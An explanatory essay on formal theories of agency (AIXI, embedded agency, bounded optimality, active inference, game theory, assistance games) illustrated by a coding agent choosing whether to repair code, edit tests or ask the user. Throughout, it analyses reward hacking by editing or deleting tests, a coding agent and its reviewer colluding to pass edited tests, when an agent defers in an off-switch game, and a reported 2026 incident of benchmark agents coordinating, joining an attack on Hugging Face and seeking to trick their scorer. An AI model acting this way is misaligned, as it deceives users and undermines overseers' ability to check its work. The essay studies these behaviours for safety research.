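Suppose AIXI takes over the coding job, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. In one, a reward of 1 arrives whenever the tests pass. In the other, which is 3 bits longer, the reward arrives only if the tests pass and nobody has edited them. The shorter program has 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If editing the tests is sure to make them pass, the expected reward from editing is about 0.89. If AIXI edits the tests and gets no reward, the shorter program no longer fits the history, so AIXI rules it out.

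If the true environment is in the mixture, AIXI's predictions about the results of actions it takes converge to the truth, but its predictions about actions it never tries need not. For example, if AIXI starts out convinced that asking the user leads to disaster, it may never ask, and so never learn otherwise.

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to perform well in a wide range of environments. Formally, the intelligence of a policy π is

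Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A program that plays perfectly in one environment with a 20-bit description, and gets no reward in any other, scores about one millionth. AIXI has the highest score, but this follows almost directly from the definitions, since it maximises reward in the same mixture. The scores also depend on the programming language, because an environment with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

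No computer can run AIXI. To calculate the mixture, it would have to determine which programs ever produce the history that the agent has seen. Some programs run forever without producing it, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can always distinguish a program that never finishes from one that is slow. A computer could keep running more programs for longer, and its estimate of the mixture would rise towards the true value, but it could not calculate how far the estimate still was from that value.

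Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most time t. It needs about t × 2ˡ computing steps for each action. Even if l is only 100 bits, that is more than 10³⁰ × t steps. A practical approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being told the rules. So AIXI can guide the design of an algorithm for small environments, but it remains an ideal model. The goal of research on bounded optimality is instead to find the best program that a given machine can run.

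### An agent inside its environment

AIXI also assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, a problem that more computing power wouldn't remove. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating him. A coding agent, however, runs on a computer that its own commands can change. If AIXI were in that position, it would plan as if it would keep choosing the best actions even after a command that replaced the file containing its program.

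AIXI cannot solve this problem by learning. It is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so none of those environments contains AIXI itself.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) divides the difficulties of an agent that is part of its world into four problems. In one of these, decision theory, the agent has to consider actions it will not take, although its choice is a fact about the world like any other. In their example, an agent that knows its own source code can take $5 or $10. If it proves that it will take the $5, the statement "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because the "if" part is false. An agent that relies on such statements will take the $5. Some agents that search for proofs about themselves make this mistake.

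The problem of embedded world-models is that the agent is smaller than its world. A coding agent can't hold a complete model of the computer it runs on, because that computer also contains the agent and its model. The agent's hypotheses therefore don't include the true world, so it loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions will become accurate.

Robust delegation is the problem of building or instructing another agent, possibly a more capable one, so that it serves the first agent's goals. Suppose the coding agent tells a stronger assistant to make the failing tests pass, and the assistant deletes the tests. The instruction was an adequate proxy for the goal until a capable optimiser followed it.

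Subsystem alignment raises the same worry about an agent's own parts. To solve a hard problem, an agent might search through many small programs and keep whichever scores best. If that program pursues a goal, the goal may have matched the score during the search but may diverge from it later.

### Replies from logic and universal learning

*Logical induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), addresses one part of the world-model problem. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A coding agent may have the full source code of a function and still not have worked out whether it ever returns a negative number, even though the code determines the answer.

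A logical inductor treats each mathematical sentence as a stock and gives it a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. As Levine explains, a slow process proves more and more theorems while traders buy and sell. By definition, no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit. If the inductor kept pricing certain provable sentences at 0.5 and a fast program could recognise them, a trader could buy them all and profit without limit as the proofs came in. The inductor's prices for provable sentences that a fast program can recognise must therefore approach 1, even before the proofs arrive.

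Logical induction gives a computable agent a principled way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about its own program. But its guarantee concerns the long run and doesn't limit how wrong those probabilities can be at any given time. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction helps with self-knowledge but mostly doesn't address delegation or subsystems.

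Wyeth and Hutter tested the most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world, which is to use one universal mixture to predict both the agent's actions and everything it observes. They call the result joint AIXI. In the simplest environment they consider, each reward copies the preceding action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the mixture's predictions never converge to this rule. The proof needs an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so its behavior in practice is still unknown. They also found that adjusting the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment it can compute.

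They consider reflective AIXI more promising. It uses a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to make the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so the agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain it. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

Meulemans and colleagues build on this work. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each describing the environment and the agent together, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even while other agents in that universe are learning too. The researchers use reflective oracles to construct a set of hypotheses that meets this condition.

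An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of a coding agent work on the same project, and each could save time by leaving the tedious checks to the other. A copy that is about to skip the checks should expect the other to skip them too. Meulemans and colleagues show that such reasoning can lead identical agents to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where classical game theory recommends defection. Critics object that one copy's choice does not cause the other's. The universal version also needs unlimited computation, so it cannot be run in practice.

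## The agent as a reasoner with limited computation

In the examples so far, the coding agent compared its options without using any time or computing power. Real agents need both, and an agent that insists on finding the best option can do worse than one that settles early for a decent one. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that meets a predator. If the antelope considered every possible escape route, the predator would eat it before it chose one.

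The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers "satisfice", meaning that they stop at the first option that is good enough. Later researchers wanted to calculate how good an option must be before the agent stops looking, and concluded that the model should include the time and computation that deciding takes.

The obvious way to account for this computation is to have the agent maximise U(π) − C(π), where U(π) is the utility of a policy π and C(π) is a penalty for the computation needed to work it out. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, object that this is just another maximisation problem, and usually a harder one. Solving it also takes computation, which C leaves out. Adding a penalty for that computation creates yet another problem that takes computation to solve, and so on without end. One way to avoid this regress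 is to have the designer do the optimising in advance. Another is to assume that the agent cannot foresee when its resources will run out.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, take the first way. They start from the distinction between an agent function and the program that implements it. A perfectly rational agent has whichever function f scores best in its environments E:

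f* = arg max V(f, E)

where V is the expected utility of the resulting course of events. In most environments no program can produce this function, because the right action takes too long to compute. Russell and Subramanian therefore take the maximum over programs. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = arg max V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over the programs that the machine M can run. V now includes the effects of delay, since the world keeps changing while the program computes.

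A chess program could in principle find the right move by searching every line of play to the end, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time. Among the programs that fit into 8 megabytes of memory, at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules. A real machine could meet this standard by running such a program, although nobody knows which program it is.

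The best program need not be the one that comes closest to the ideal. Suppose the coding agent has three ways to repair the fault. A quick patch takes 2 minutes and works with probability 0.2, a local fix takes 5 minutes and works with probability 0.5, and a thorough rewrite takes 7 minutes and works with probability 0.7. These numbers come from an example by Russell and Subramanian, who use seconds and unnamed procedures. If the agent has exactly 10 minutes, it should start the rewrite. But suppose the user is equally likely to end the session at any moment in those 10 minutes and will take whatever is ready. The agent then has a 0.3 probability of finishing the rewrite in time, so the rewrite succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The local fix succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better.

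On a machine four times as fast, the rewrite takes less than 2 minutes and is worth 0.58, and no other sequence is worth more. A correct prediction about which repair the agent will try can therefore become wrong when the developer buys faster hardware, even though the agent's goals stay the same.

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated machine that reads postcodes and must drop each letter into a bin before the next one arrives. A real sorter of the time used a single neural network. At the most productive speed in the simulation, an optimised sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

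In these examples, a designer or a learning algorithm has to find the agent's program. The agent does not optimise its own thinking, so the regress does not arise. For their simple agents, Russell and Subramanian proved that a learned program is probably close to the best if the learning algorithm finds nearly the best procedure for each running time and accurately estimates that procedure's quality. They expect strict bounded optimality to be much harder to achieve for more complicated agents.

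The strict standard also changes whenever the hardware does, so they define a looser one. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some fixed number k, running it on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as running any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. A program can meet this standard whatever the deadline by running a series of procedures, one after another, designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In their example with three procedures, a machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted work.

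Bounded optimality defines an ideal agent relative to a particular machine. It addresses one part of the problem of embedded agency, which is that the agent runs on a finite computer. The designer looks for the program that scores best on a utility function, but the program need not represent that function. The best coding agent for a small machine might be a list of rules that contains nothing like a belief about the user. Bounded optimality is more useful as a specification for designers than for predicting a large neural network, because nobody can identify the best program for such a network.

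### Utility minus the cost of deciding

Ortega and colleagues keep the expected utility formula but add a penalty for deliberation, which they model as a random search. Before deliberating, the agent has a default policy Q, which gives the probability of each action a when the agent acts out of habit. Deliberation changes Q into a new policy P, and the penalty depends on how far P departs from Q.

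The penalty for narrowing the options down to a set that has probability p under the default must depend only on p, rise as p falls, and add up if the agent narrows the options in stages. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, so the penalty is −(1/β) log p for some positive constant β. An agent that draws options at random needs 1/p draws on average to hit the set, so the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the expected length of the search.

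For a whole policy, the same reasoning leads to a cost of (1/β) D(P‖Q), where

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a) ÷ Q(a))

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) The agent chooses P to maximise

J(P) = Σₐ P(a)U(a) − (1/β) D(P‖Q)

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a. At the maximum, the agent gains nothing by moving a little probability from one action to another. That requires U(a) − (1/β) log(P(a) ÷ Q(a)) to have the same value for every action, and solving for P gives

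P(a) = Q(a) exp(βU(a)) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The constant β measures how much the agent can deliberate. At β = 0 the agent follows its default policy, and as β grows it approaches an expected utility maximiser. Ortega and Braun show that β behaves much like the number of options an agent samples before taking the best one.

This agent avoids the regress because it does not reason about its own limits; it searches until something interrupts it. An observer can then use J to describe the result as a trade-off between utility and the amount of computation used, but this is an as-if model because the agent never calculated that trade-off.

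### Short and long deliberation in the coding agent

For the coding agent, let utility be 1 if the code works and 0 otherwise, and let the default policy give each option a probability of one third. At β = 2, the weights exp(βU) are 3.32 for repairing the code, 1.11 for editing the tests and 4.95 for asking the user. Dividing each weight by their total gives the probability that the agent chooses that option.

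| Action | Expected utility | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Edit the tests | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.0005 |
| Ask the user | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

An expected utility maximiser would ask every time. At β = 2, that policy would be worse than choosing at random. Its expected utility is 0.8, but the penalty for singling out one option from three is ½ log 3, or about 0.55, which leaves 0.25. Choosing at random has an expected utility of 0.48 and no penalty. The mixture in the table has a value of 0.57 after its penalty is subtracted.

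An agent can follow this rule without calculating the probabilities. It draws an action from its default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − 0.8)), where 0.8 is the highest expected utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 10, it always accepts asking, accepts repairing 14% of the time, and accepts editing about one time in 1,800, so it needs 2.6 draws on average. Adding more options does not lengthen the search as long as the mix of good and bad ones stays the same, so the method suits problems with too many options to check.

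The model also suggests a test for developers, which is to give the agent a bigger reasoning budget and see whether it edits tests more or less often. If the agent wants working code and edits tests only because it deliberates too little, it should edit them less often. In the table, editing falls from 12% to 0.05% as β increases. If the agent wants passing tests, the expected utilities are 0.6, 0.95 and 0.8, and the same increase in β raises editing from 45% to 80%.

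The cost in this model covers only part of the work of deciding. It depends on how many options the agent examines, and the model assumes that looking up the expected utility of each one takes a fixed amount of computation. For a real coding agent, estimating that a repair will work with probability 0.6 may be the hardest part of the job. Ortega and Braun leave open how their cost relates to the time and memory that algorithms use.

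### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, starts from perception. The agent's world-model gives a joint probability p(o, s) for each observation o and hidden state s. When the agent observes o, it needs a belief q(s) about the state. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, p(s | o), but computing it takes a sum over every possible state. The agent therefore considers only beliefs of some simple form, and adopts the one with the lowest variational free energy:

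F(q, o) = Σₛ q(s) log(q(s) ÷ p(o, s)) = D(q ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

The last term, −log p(o), is the agent's surprise at the observation. Changing the belief q does not affect this term, so lowering F brings q closer to the exact answer. Levine explains that the agent can use the first expression, which does not require the sum that makes Bayes' rule hard to compute.

For example, the coding agent might think that the fault is in the code with probability 0.8 and in an outdated test with probability 0.2. It then reads a commit message that it would expect with probability 0.1 if the code were at fault and 0.6 if the test were. If it keeps its old belief, F is 1.94. Changing the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the exact Bayesian answer, lowers F to 1.61. No belief can lower F further, because 1.61 is the surprise.

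To choose actions, the agent also needs a goal. For Levine's active predictor, this is the distribution g over preferred observations. A creature whose g puts nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. The predictor scores each policy π by its expected free energy and prefers low scores:

G(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(oₜ)] − Σₜ I(sₜ; oₜ)

The first term is the expected surprise, measured against the goal. In the second term, I is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation.

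Minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected utility, where the utility of a course of events is u = Σₜ log g(oₜ). Conversely, any bounded utility function on observations equals log g plus a constant for some g. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) applies the method to a system of several language models and converts preference scores into log-probabilities in this way.

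The translation covers only utilities that depend on what the agent observes. If g favours a log of passing tests, the agent can produce that log by editing the tests. A designer who wants working code has to find an observation that tracks whether the code works, such as the result of checks the agent cannot edit.

The second term has no counterpart in the utility maximiser, which values information only for the better choices it leads to.

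### What a question to the user is worth

Suppose the coding agent thinks the user is equally likely to want either of two behaviours. It could ask the user which one, or run the unchanged tests again. Neither step immediately produces working code, so an expected utility maximiser that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to prefer either. The active predictor assigns the question a value of log 2, about 0.69, because the reply will reveal which behaviour the user wants, and assigns the second test run a value of 0. If the agent were already 95% sure what the user wanted, the question would be worth only 0.20.

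Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, supports this reading by showing that an agent that minimises expected free energy approximates the best possible reinforcement learner through the value it puts on information. But *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that, even for agents with exact beliefs and preferences so sharp that reward outweighs everything else, the standard method is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead. A recursive version, which works out what the agent would do after each possible observation, maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

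The information term can also mislead an agent that does plan ahead. The value of 0.8 for asking already includes the benefit of the user's reply. Suppose the user dislikes interruptions, which lowers the value of asking to 0.5, below the 0.6 for repairing. If log g is 1 higher for working code than for broken code, these values are on the same scale as the information term. Adding 0.69 for information then counts the benefit of the reply a second time and raises asking to 1.19, so the agent interrupts the user anyway, unless it would learn almost as much from attempting the repair.

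Estimating the value of information takes computation too. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes the procedure: the agent simulates an observation, updates its belief, compares the new belief with the old one, and repeats these steps to get a reliable average. An agent that does this for every option can use much of the computation it saved by not planning.

### The dark room and the charge of excluding nothing

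If agents minimise surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. A coding agent could similarly replace every test with one that always passes, making its log perfectly predictable.

One standard reply to the dark-room objection is that, when choosing actions, the agent measures surprise against its goal distribution. A hungry animal leaves a dark room because its observations there are far from the ones it prefers. This answers the objection, but it explains the animal's behavior by its preferences, and a utility function would do that just as well. The other standard reply is that the agent values information and has nothing to learn in the dark room. This reply works only while the agent still has something to learn elsewhere.

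*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) weakens the second reply by arguing that the most natural extension of variational free energy into the future has no term that rewards learning. Expected free energy equals that extension minus the expected information gain, so the agent's curiosity comes from how researchers defined the formula, not from minimising surprise. The paper proposes another formula meant to keep the curiosity but derive it better.

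Critics also charge that the free-energy principle rules out no behaviour. The principle is the broader claim that anything that maintains itself, such as a cell or an animal, behaves as if it minimises free energy. A researcher who can choose any world-model and any goal distribution can fit almost any behaviour, because one can always construct an objective for which a given policy is optimal, as Ortega and colleagues note.

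In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) defines agency as a balance between curiosity and "empowerment", meaning control over future states. Kapelko concedes that the definition has weak formal grounds, but reports finding no common instrumental goal, such as acquiring resources, outside it. The paper lists several of these goals, including self-improvement, under "curiosity or empowerment". Categories this broad would probably also fit a very different list of goals, so the result is little evidence for the definition.

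Defenders of the free energy principle often reply that it is a framework, like the principle of least action in physics, and that only the models people build with it can be right or wrong. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) makes the conditional claim that expected free energy can be used to simulate fairly lifelike behaviour "given a suitable generative model". The defenders' reply is fair, but it means that all the predictions must come from the particular model. A researcher who says only that the coding agent minimises free energy has predicted nothing about it. If she also specifies its world-model and goal distribution, she can make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as that the agent will ask fewer questions as it becomes surer of what the user wants.

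### Choosing the default policy and the goal distribution

The uniform default in the worked example is not a neutral choice, because the probabilities depend on how the modeller lists the options. The example treats editing the tests as one of three options. A modeller could instead list deleting, skipping and weakening the tests separately, each with an expected utility of 0.05. With a uniform default over these five options, the total probability of editing at β = 2 rises from 12% to 29%, although nothing about the agent has changed. To get back to 12%, the modeller has to divide editing's original default probability of one third among the three ways of editing.

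The default could also reflect training. If the agent learned on tasks that rewarded passing tests, its default probabilities might be 0.10 for repairing, 0.85 for editing and 0.05 for asking. At β = 2 it would edit the tests 62% of the time, even if its utility function valued only working code.

How much an agent cares is also hard to separate from how much it thinks. An agent with β = 2 and a utility of 1 for working code makes the same choices as one with β = 1 and a utility of 2. Ortega and colleagues treat such decision problems as equivalent when they also have the same overall value. They add that disagreement about what the quantities mean is one reason more people have not adopted their theory.

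Measuring the default would remove some of this freedom. A developer could record what a coding agent does when it has to act without reasoning first, fit β and the utilities to its choices under one reasoning budget, and test the fitted model under another. In some training methods the default is already known. Developers who fine-tune a language model often penalise its divergence from an earlier version, and the best policy under that penalty has the same formula as P, with the earlier version as Q. This penalty is meant to limit changes in the model's behaviour and does not represent the computation used in reasoning.

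*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) describes another approach, in which the modeller also optimises the default policy. The paper contrasts this with active inference, which combines utility and the default policy into one fixed distribution, so the modeller cannot optimise them separately.

A modeller who uses a goal distribution g must choose how sharp to make it, and a utility function requires no such choice. Multiplying every utility by ten makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, but making g sharper gives the goal more weight relative to information. Suppose the user is away, the agent must choose between repairing the code and editing the tests, and g favours a log of passing tests. If the agent repairs the code, it can learn from the log whether the code works, and that information is worth 0.67. If it edits the tests,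 it learns almost nothing, worth about 0.003. The agent repairs the code for the sake of the information if g gives a passing log a probability below about 0.87, and edits the tests if the probability is higher. The theory does not fix this probability, so a modeller would have to estimate it from how the agent trades information against passing tests in other tasks.

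## The agent as a player among other agents

So far, the coding agent's chances of success have not depended on how often it edits the tests. But a developer who finds edited tests may start checking the test files after each job. The value of editing then depends on how often she checks, which depends on how often she expects the agent to edit. Game theorists would model the agent and the developer as players who each choose a policy based on what the other is likely to do.

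Suppose the user is away, so the agent can only repair the code or edit the tests, and it cares only about passing tests. If the developer checks a job and finds edited tests, she rejects the work and the agent gets nothing. If she checks a share q of jobs, editing is worth 0.95(1 − q) to the agent and repairing is worth 0.6, so editing is better only when q is below about 0.37. Suppose each check lowers the developer's utility by 0.1 and catching an edit spares her a loss of 0.5. Checking is then worthwhile only if the agent edits more than 20% of the time. If the agent always edited, she would always check, so it would stop editing, after which she would stop checking and it would start again. The only case in which neither has a reason to change is when the agent edits the tests in 20% of jobs and the developer checks about 37% of all jobs.

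If the agent got better at repairs and they worked 80% of the time, it would still edit in 20% of jobs in this game, because that share depends on the developer's costs. The developer would check less often, in about 16% of jobs.

A model that includes other agents does not always have to be a game. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that if the other players' policies are fixed, a modeller can combine them with the rest of the world into a "subjective environment", which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. A fixed policy can still react to what the agent does. For example, a developer might always check for a week after catching an edit. A game is needed when the others choose their policies in response to the agent's policy, as when a developer studies how often the agent edits before deciding how closely to supervise it.

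### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A game specifies the players, the policies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of policies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy. Editing in 20% of jobs and checking 37% of jobs is a Nash equilibrium.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of two coding agents on one project, an agent cooperates by doing the tedious checks and defects by leaving them to the other agent. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

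| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

Repeating the game indefinitely changes this result. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, an agent gains nothing by defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium. But defecting in every round is still an equilibrium.

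### Agents that predict each other

The definition of an equilibrium does not explain how players would reach one, but in 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how they could in repeated games. If each player gives some positive probability to the policies the others actually use, and acts optimally on its beliefs, the players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching policies. Kalai and Lehrer called that positive probability a "grain of truth".

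The condition is hard to meet. Leike and colleagues start with a small set of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. An agent that expects its opponent to use one of these policies does best by using one itself, so two such agents each have a grain of truth. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be a policy outside the set, which the other agent has never considered. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about which of those policies an opponent uses.

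An agent can't solve the problem by running its opponent's program to see what it will do. If both agents try this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*).

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, the imaginary device behind reflective AIXI, which any program can consult. A program asks it whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (It also fills in an answer for programs that never finish.)

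This freedom to answer at random avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle may answer at random when both outputs are equally likely.

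With a reflective oracle, a program can calculate a best reply to other programs that use the same oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that the resulting set of policies contains every computable policy and the best policies for Bayesian agents with beliefs about the set. They also showed that an algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, though, as with AIXI's mixture, nobody can tell how close the approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

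Even with a grain of truth, agents that don't know the game may never reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second wins a third of the rounds and could win two thirds by always playing tails. It never tries this because it began with a strong belief that any policy but its own would forfeit all future reward. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. They draw a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs, act on it for a while, and then draw again, which makes them explore enough to converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable game. They may still be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, a coding agent might learn how its developer reacts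 to an occasional edit without learning how she would react if it deleted the whole test suite.

### Programs that read each other's source code

A program can sometimes read another program's source code before it acts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes Moshe Tennenholtz's notion of a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the "meta-game" of choosing which program to play. One program that can reach such an equilibrium cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but they defect if a comment is added to one copy's code.

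*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, using Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

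When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, and it seems equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. Let □φ stand for the statement that a proof of φ exists. The theorem says that if the axioms prove "□φ implies φ", they also prove φ. The argument has four steps:

- Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
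- If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate.
- This follows from the two programs' code, so the axioms prove "□φ implies φ".
- By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove φ, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

The same argument does not work for defection, because FairBot looks only for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none.

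*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this result to show that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. With the payoffs above, a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 and a program that cooperates gets at most 2, so neither player can get more than 2 by submitting a different program. The classical result still holds for players that cannot read each other's code.

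FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it will cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

These programs search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. A version that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough, but Levine lists finding that limit as an open problem. He also describes programs that simulate their opponent instead, and occasionally act without simulating so that the simulations end. For example, a program could cooperate without simulating 5% of the time and otherwise copy its opponent's simulated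 move. Two such programs always cooperate, and their chain of simulations involves 20 programs on average. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.1 against one of them.

Current coding agents run on neural networks, and having a copy of a network is not enough to prove what it will do. The theorems show that transparency can make cooperation possible, but they don't predict how these agents will behave. Cooperation can also be harmful. Levine warns that programs that can read each other might collude against the people they work for. For example, a coding agent and the agent that reviews its changes could agree to let edited tests through.

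### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system have the same utility function, but only the person knows what it is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the reward that both receive at each step as

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ describes the goal. The assistant can't observe θ, but it can learn about it from what the human does. In a coding task, they suggest, θ could be a set of test cases that the solution should pass.

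In this model, the project's tests are evidence of what the user wants, but they may be incomplete or out of date. Editing them does not change θ, so it brings no reward unless the user wanted different tests. An agent that learns to win the user's approval could gain by hiding a bad edit, but an agent in an assistance game gains nothing by deceiving the user. It also has a reason to ask about unclear instructions and to learn when the user reverses one of its changes.

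The assistance game also suggests when an agent should let a person overrule it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) re-examines the "off-switch game", in which an assistant can act, do nothing, or let the person decide whether it acts. Suppose the coding agent wants to change a test it thinks is out of date. The change is worth 1 to the user if the agent is right and −2 if it is wrong, and the agent gives itself a 70% chance of being right. Making the change has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Letting the user decide has an expected value of 0.7 if she never makes mistakes, because she will block a bad change.

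If she decides wrongly with probability e, letting her decide is worth 0.7(1 − e) − 0.6e, which is more than acting is worth only if e is below about 0.46. If the agent is 95% sure it is right, e must be below about 0.1 for deferring to be better. A confident agent that considers its user unreliable therefore has little reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the assistant always stays under supervision if the human is fully rational. If the human makes mistakes, it stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

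All of this depends on the assistant's model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues note that once the human's policy is fixed, the assistance game becomes a POMDP for the assistant. They trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated human completed 71% of the goal with 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% with 158 actions when the assistant helped. The assistant also reduced how many actions real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. So the model can be useful with real people, at least when they can see a complete plan of what they want, but someone who asks for a change to a program may not know what she wants until she tries it.

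The user may also be unable to rank her options. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who have to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different occasions. Suppose she can't decide whether to make code faster if that makes it harder to read. If the agent keeps making her choose, it may interpret her inconsistent answers as mistakes, and so have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that the options are incomparable.

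### Where one agent ends and another begins

All these models begin with a list of players, but what counts as a player is not always obvious. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents interacted. Its investigators relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records and did not have time to check all the results.

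The agents could count as one agent, a single policy run many times with a different history each time, since many were instances of the same or similar models. METR suggests that this similarity may be why they understood messages that seemed to lack essential context. But their conflicts are hard to explain if there was only one agent. They set up "holds" and "vetoes" to stay out of each other's way but sometimes ignored them, and they complained when others overwrote their work. One posted under another's name by mistake, and another refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious.

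They could instead count as separate players, each with its own task and budget. Many wanted to find a way to trick the program they thought would score their work, and any discovery would help them all. Game theory predicts that selfish players in this position will leave the search to others. METR noticed no such free-riding and found very little explicit trade. Some agents even ran experiments that risked their own tasks and could benefit only the others.

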